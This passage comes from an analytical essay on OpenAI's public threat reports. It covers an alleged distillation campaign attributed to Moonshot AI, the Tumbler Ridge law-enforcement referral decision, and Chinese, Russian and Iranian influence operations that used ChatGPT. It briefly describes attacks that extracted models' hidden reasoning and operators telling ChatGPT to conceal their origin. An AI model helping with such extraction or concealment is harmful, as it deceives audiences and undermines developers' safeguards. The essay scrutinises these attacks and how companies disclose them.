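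Meserole had advised Congress in June to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. He directs the Forum, which runs one of those channels, so he is not neutral, but a new center would have taken time to earn the companies' trust.

### The accusation against Moonshot AI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI publicly accused a competitor in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models. This reasoning is the internal record of how a model works through a task, and OpenAI hides it from users partly because a competitor could use it to learn how to reproduce the model's abilities.

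The activity began in early July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The prompts on July 24 and 25 averaged four per user, few enough that no single account would have stood out. OpenAI was not sure that all the activity was related, but it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

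Johnson, writing for the news site CyberScoop, objected that OpenAI had given no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot. OpenAI replied that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

That reply reflects a real concern, because people who learn how a company recognized them can avoid the same mistake next time. But OpenAI could have said more without revealing much. When Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models earlier in 2026, it explained that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Outsiders can't check that either, since Anthropic keeps the data, but they know what kind of evidence it has and can consider whether someone might have faked it.

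The missing evidence matters more here than in most propaganda cases, where researchers can look up the public posts. The traces of a distillation campaign are mostly in the logs of the company under attack and the files of the company that trained on the results. OpenAI also competes with Moonshot, whose models are free or cheap. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) places the accusation in the context of growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

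Other accusations make OpenAI's more plausible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. But his claim and Anthropic's own are about Anthropic's models, and they do not establish who was behind the 15,000 accounts at OpenAI.

OpenAI was more open with its competitors about the weakness itself. It said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum. Those companies could then fix their own models and check for similar activity, whoever was responsible. On November 20, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes its layers of defense and the lessons for the rest of the industry.

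### What governments receive

OpenAI says least about what it gives to governments. In August 2024 it passed information about the Iranian operation Storm-2035 to government contacts. Later, after banning dozens of accounts in the fake job applicant cases, it shared "insights about the fraudulent networks" with other companies and "relevant authorities". It has also complained to Congress about competitors. According to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

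The newest example is OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which described a Russian and an Iranian propaganda operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI said it had shared information on both with the relevant authorities. It is unclear which authorities are relevant to a Russian operation in Latin America; they could be American, Argentine, Bolivian or all three.

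The Russian operators ran a front organization whose local employees, in OpenAI's judgment, did not know whom they were working for. A description of the operation's methods would not harm these employees, but a list of their names might if it reached a government that suspected them of working for Russia.

### Tumbler Ridge

In a law enforcement referral, a company tells police about a user without being asked. OpenAI alone decides whether a private conversation justifies a referral, whereas when it answers a warrant, police already suspect someone and a judge has approved the request.

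In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a ChatGPT account to police. Its automated system had flagged the account for possible violent activity, and staff reviewed and banned it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that in February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge in western Canada. The attacker also died.

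Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on February 24. The company published its February threat report the next day, and on February 26 its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary said that reviewers had considered a referral in June but had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time.

OpenAI had since loosened its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Reviewers previously looked for a plan, but now look for a credible and imminent risk, which they can find even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today.

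Outsiders cannot check that statement because OpenAI has not published the conversations. OpenAI also made the judgment after learning what the user went on to do, and almost any disturbing conversation looks like a warning in hindsight. The criteria still include the word "imminent", although the attack came about eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would refer the same account now, its reviewers must be interpreting that word very loosely.

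O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had started "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought the June account back to the reviewers' attention.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed, and shared it with police. A banned propagandist who comes back can write more tweets, but closing a potentially violent user's account mainly means OpenAI can no longer see what the person is doing, unless it also tells someone who can act.

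### The case against frequent referrals

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom are harmless. With that many users, even very accurate reviewers can refer more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million people use ChatGPT and 500 of them are planning serious violence. If OpenAI's process caught 90 percent of those 500 and wrongly flagged only one in every 100,000 of the others, it would refer 450 dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve referrals would be mistakes.

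Some of the 5,000 would be novelists, angry teenagers, or people frightened by their own thoughts. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People who come to expect one may also stop telling ChatGPT about their violent thoughts, and it would then have no chance to calm them down or direct them to help. The risk is greater in countries whose police pursue dissidents, a practice OpenAI's threat reports describe.

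However, a referral does not establish guilt, and police can decide that there is nothing to worry about. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they never had the chance to make that decision. Police may also know things OpenAI can't see, such as that a person owns guns or has threatened a neighbor, and a vague conversation may be the information they lack. This is a good argument for referring somewhat more people than OpenAI did in June 2025, provided that police have the time and training to sort harmless cases from dangerous ones. If they receive thousands of weak referrals, they may miss a dangerous person.

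O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement so that referrals arrive quickly, get better at detecting banned users who return, and direct people in distress to local helplines. OpenAI would also periodically reassess the sensitivity of its automated flagging, although in June 2025 that system had worked and the human reviewers had decided not to call the police. The company promised to keep working with the Canadian government on its referral criteria, including on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The letter contains no figures on how many users OpenAI refers or how often police find a real threat. Canadians would need those figures to judge whether the new threshold is too high or too low.

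## The reports of June to October 2026 and the charge of selectivity

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, a report on two small propaganda campaigns linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC). One campaign criticized American data centers, which OpenAI needs to train and run its models. The company therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, and several journalists pointed out how well the findings suited it.

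### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

In the first campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about electricity prices. Some drew on reporting by a real regional newspaper and were about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. The comments blamed data centers for rising prices and argued that ordinary households paid for them. Accounts posing as Americans posted the material on X with links to genuine news stories.

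The same operators also targeted overseas critics of the Chinese government. They asked the models to insult Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the models refused to write personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and urged a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about America's "dark side".

The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Investigator Albert Zhang said at OpenAI's public event that month that they were active during Beijing business hours. Singapore and Malaysia share that time zone and also use Simplified Chinese, so these signs alone would not prove that the operators were in China. The operators also had ChatGPT edit work reports, which are better evidence. OpenAI concluded from the reports that the operators were probably a social media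 team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One report discussed how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep spares, and stop the platform from noticing that the accounts worked together.

OpenAI did not name the company, although Zhang said he had given its name to an AI agent and asked it for a background report based on Chinese-language sources. With the name, readers could have searched the same sources. OpenAI had named STOIC, the Israeli campaign firm, in 2024.

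The operators of the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", wanted cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts behind the posts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The prompts used the vocabulary of China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

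OpenAI connected this campaign to a smear against itself. From late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked and that this had harmed their lives. OpenAI, the target of these claims, called them entirely false, and readers have only its word on whether any data leaked. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so investigators relied on public behavior. The accounts repeatedly promoted posts from "Tech and Tariffs", and once accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet were new and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them independently. Coordination is therefore likely, though a service that rents out fake accounts could have worked for two different clients.

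OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* gives the two campaigns ratings of 1 and 2. The 2 would fit "Data Center Bandwagon", which Ben Nimmo said had operated on both X and Facebook. Its audience was still tiny. Zhang said some of its posts had about three views, which he suspected were his own, Nimmo's and the operator's.

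### Why the June report drew criticism

In early June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the White House and the FBI to look into foreign campaigns against AI development. Their letter relied on reports by an energy industry advocacy group and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency think tank, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement*. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reported that Senator Tom Cotton requested a Justice Department investigation the same day OpenAI published its report.

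Gizmodo called the OpenAI report "a convenient narrative" for companies facing local opposition, since they can more easily dismiss opponents whose views seem to come from a foreign misinformation campaign. TechSpot objected that OpenAI wrote that the accounts "claimed" data centers were raising electricity prices, when Bloomberg had found large increases near data centers. TechSpot also cited a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data center built near their homes, up from 42 percent nine months earlier, which is too large a change for a few posts with three views to explain.

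This criticism comes mainly from journalists. Dina Sadek, an analyst at Nimmo's former employer Graphika, told WIRED that domestic actors were leading the online opposition to data centers. That weakens the politicians' theory but is consistent with OpenAI's findings. The journalists' suspicion is also compatible with Darren Linvill's older worry that Nimmo has reasons to play down impact, because a report on a failed Chinese campaign can make both China look hostile and ChatGPT look harmless.

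OpenAI replied that it had never blamed China for the opposition to data centers. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the campaign had succeeded. OpenAI objected to the operatives posing as Americans, and Zhang said at the June event that Xi Jinping was welcome to criticize American data centers under his own name.

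The report repeatedly acknowledges that the concerns are genuine, which answers the accusation that OpenAI tried to discredit the opposition with false findings. That acknowledgment does not explain why two campaigns that hardly anyone saw needed their own report. OpenAI's reason was that they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. An OpenAI official also told reporters that this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models in the data center debate. There was a precedent for concern in 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack rare earth companies that threatened China's hold on the market, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant documented. These are decent reasons to publish the findings, but they would have applied equally to two entries in a longer report.

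PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) predicted that such reports would fuel the story of foreign interference whatever they concluded. Five days later, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cited the findings to argue for sanctions on Chinese contractors. OpenAI had written that "PRC-origin influence operators" were testing narratives, but the brief attributed the testing to Beijing and did not mention that the campaign had failed.

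OpenAI can't control how others use its work, but some of its own staff were less careful than others. Chris Nicholson of the global affairs team, who hosted the June event, described Americans with legitimate opinions as "getting influenced". Nimmo had to add that this could happen only if they saw the posts.

### Which countries appear

If OpenAI chose its cases to suit American foreign policy, the countries in its reports should show it. Six of the reports are fairly easy to count by probable origin:

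| Report | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Israel) |
| June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 (Cambodia, Philippines) |
| June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

The June 2025 row uses the six countries listed in *New OpenAI Report* (Kurko, 2025) and counts a Russian-speaking malware author as Russian. Of the 25 cases, 22 come from four states that the US government treats as adversaries.

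The other round-ups are harder to count because they include a hoax, gambling spam and surveillance plans by individual users. Their cases also come from a wider range of countries. The October 2025 report covered scam networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, according to Anvilogic (2025), and the hoax in the October 2024 report probably came from the United States. Nimmo has also mentioned domestic operations in Rwanda and the Philippines. The mentions of the Philippines and Israel show that OpenAI does not automatically spare American partners. But no American political campaign or government contractor appears in the six reports in the table.

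Much of this pattern could arise without any political choice. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so anyone using ChatGPT there is already breaking its rules. Its investigators also look for mismatches of language and time zone, which point toward foreign users. A consultant in Ohio who runs fake American accounts writes in English during American hours, and so looks much more like an ordinary customer. Outside leads may strengthen the pattern, since Microsoft, which supplied several, specializes in tracking state-backed groups.

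However, OpenAI's priorities are not neutral either. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI (2025) described its disclosures as supporting efforts by "U.S. and allied governments" and others to prevent abuse by adversaries. A company that looks for adversaries' operations will find more of those than of operations by allies. The table therefore reflects where OpenAI looks and what it can recognize, as well as who misuses its models, and outsiders cannot separate these factors.

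### The missing hacking cases

OpenAI's threat reports have included no hacking cases since October 2025. The February 2026 report had none, and the next three covered only influence operations. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such cases elsewhere. The closest is its September accusation that Moonshot AI copied OpenAI's models, which didn't involve breaking into anyone else's computers.

By December 2026 this gap had lasted about fourteen months, during which OpenAI's models became far better at hacking. It is a more serious omission than anything in the June report, because readers most need to know what attackers do with a model just after it becomes more capable. OpenAI may be withholding cases to avoid teaching other hackers or alerting those it is still watching, or it may be sharing them privately. But the same risks existed in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI still published useful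 accounts then.

Child safety, terrorism and violence also get little space in the threat reports, although Nimmo said that his wider team includes specialists in all three. Privacy may explain some of this, since a report on one disturbed person's conversations is more likely to expose a private individual than a report on a propaganda network. A critique published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, argues that highlighting Chinese propaganda minimizes the other damage done by text generators. It also faults OpenAI for not watermarking its models' text so that others can recognize it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting supports the general point about other harms, since it involved an important account that was not part of any operation.

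### No denominator

OpenAI has published a count of 61 operations, but not how many operations it banned without describing them or how many investigations it dropped. Zhang mentioned five possible cases a morning, which would give a single investigator over a thousand a year. Most may be false alarms, but some presumably end in bans that the public never hears about.

Without these figures, the table of countries is hard to interpret. If OpenAI banned 200 operations and half were American, a selection of 25 with no American operation would be strong evidence of bias. If it banned only a few operations beyond those 25, the selection would be nearly complete. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of banned operations by type and probable country, which would give attackers very little help.

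OpenAI cannot count the operations it never noticed, but it could report how often an outsider noticed an operation first, as a rough measure of what its own detection misses. In the October 2024 update, outsiders were first in seven of eleven cases.

A fixed schedule would also make it harder to time reports for convenience. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, urged AI companies in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* to make threat reporting routine, as social media companies have done. She wants consistent reports so that researchers and policymakers can follow operations over time. OpenAI has moved somewhat the other way. It published a broad round-up every four months from February 2025 to February 2026, but its next three reports each had a single theme.

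### What outsiders confirmed about the Burke Institute

Critics can dispute OpenAI's choice of cases and still find the individual cases convincing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, gave critics an unusual amount to check. It described ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

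The institute's website had a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia and a list of experts that included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Investigators looked at 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article that Kate Hooper co-wrote. The website credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and added her photograph.

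Reporters could check the experts' involvement by calling them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, that Susan Aaronson of George Washington University denied any connection with the institute. Another listed author learned from Fortune that the website was using her name. Some of the experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt added that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied being its partner. After receiving information from OpenAI, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It also reported that the operators had tried to place fake research papers on academic websites.

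All this confirms that the website was deceptive, but not that Russians ran it. The institute responded that citations of its work by third parties are not evidence of cooperation or funding. That is logically correct, and OpenAI itself said it could not determine how the Russian users, the institute and a few real people who represented it in Israel were connected. One public clue suggests a writer who spoke Russian or another Slavic language. An article called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages that an English or German writer would be unlikely to use. OpenAI has not published its evidence that the ChatGPT users were in Russia.

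OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three. Most of the campaign's posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### The first Category 5

On October 8, OpenAI for the first time reported an operation at Category 5, the level for amplification by prominent people. The Russians behind the operation, "Dark Clark", worked on Latin America and used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. According to Bot Mutiny, they claimed in one report to have sent an email in May 2026 in the name of a Peruvian education authority. They said the email had tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

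According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra then reported that one such event had taken place at a school. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operation received its rating because of that response.

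Anyone can look up the event, the Polish story and the politician's response. The evidence for the first step, that Russians caused the event, is weaker because it comes from employees reporting to their boss. OpenAI found that the same operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with. If the school had planned the activity anyway, the operation would not deserve a rating of 5. The schools could help settle the question by saying whether they received the email.

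The attribution is also tentative. OpenAI did not name a specific group, but it saw signs of a connection to Politology, also called La Compania, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin (Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The Iranian operation in the same report, "Bogus Bylines", was easier to verify. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen outlets. OpenAI did not identify the outlets, but journalists soon found some of them. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British website that has since removed their author pages. Another persona appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can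 post without editorial review.

NPR also asked Linvill about the case, and he gave AI more credit than OpenAI did. OpenAI said both October operations resembled those of the pre-AI age, with AI making "some of the workflows easier". Linvill said AI had helped the Iranians write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. In 2024 Nimmo had argued that AI did not solve propagandists' main problem, which was getting their material in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). But better English seems to have helped the invented journalists do this by getting their work past editors.
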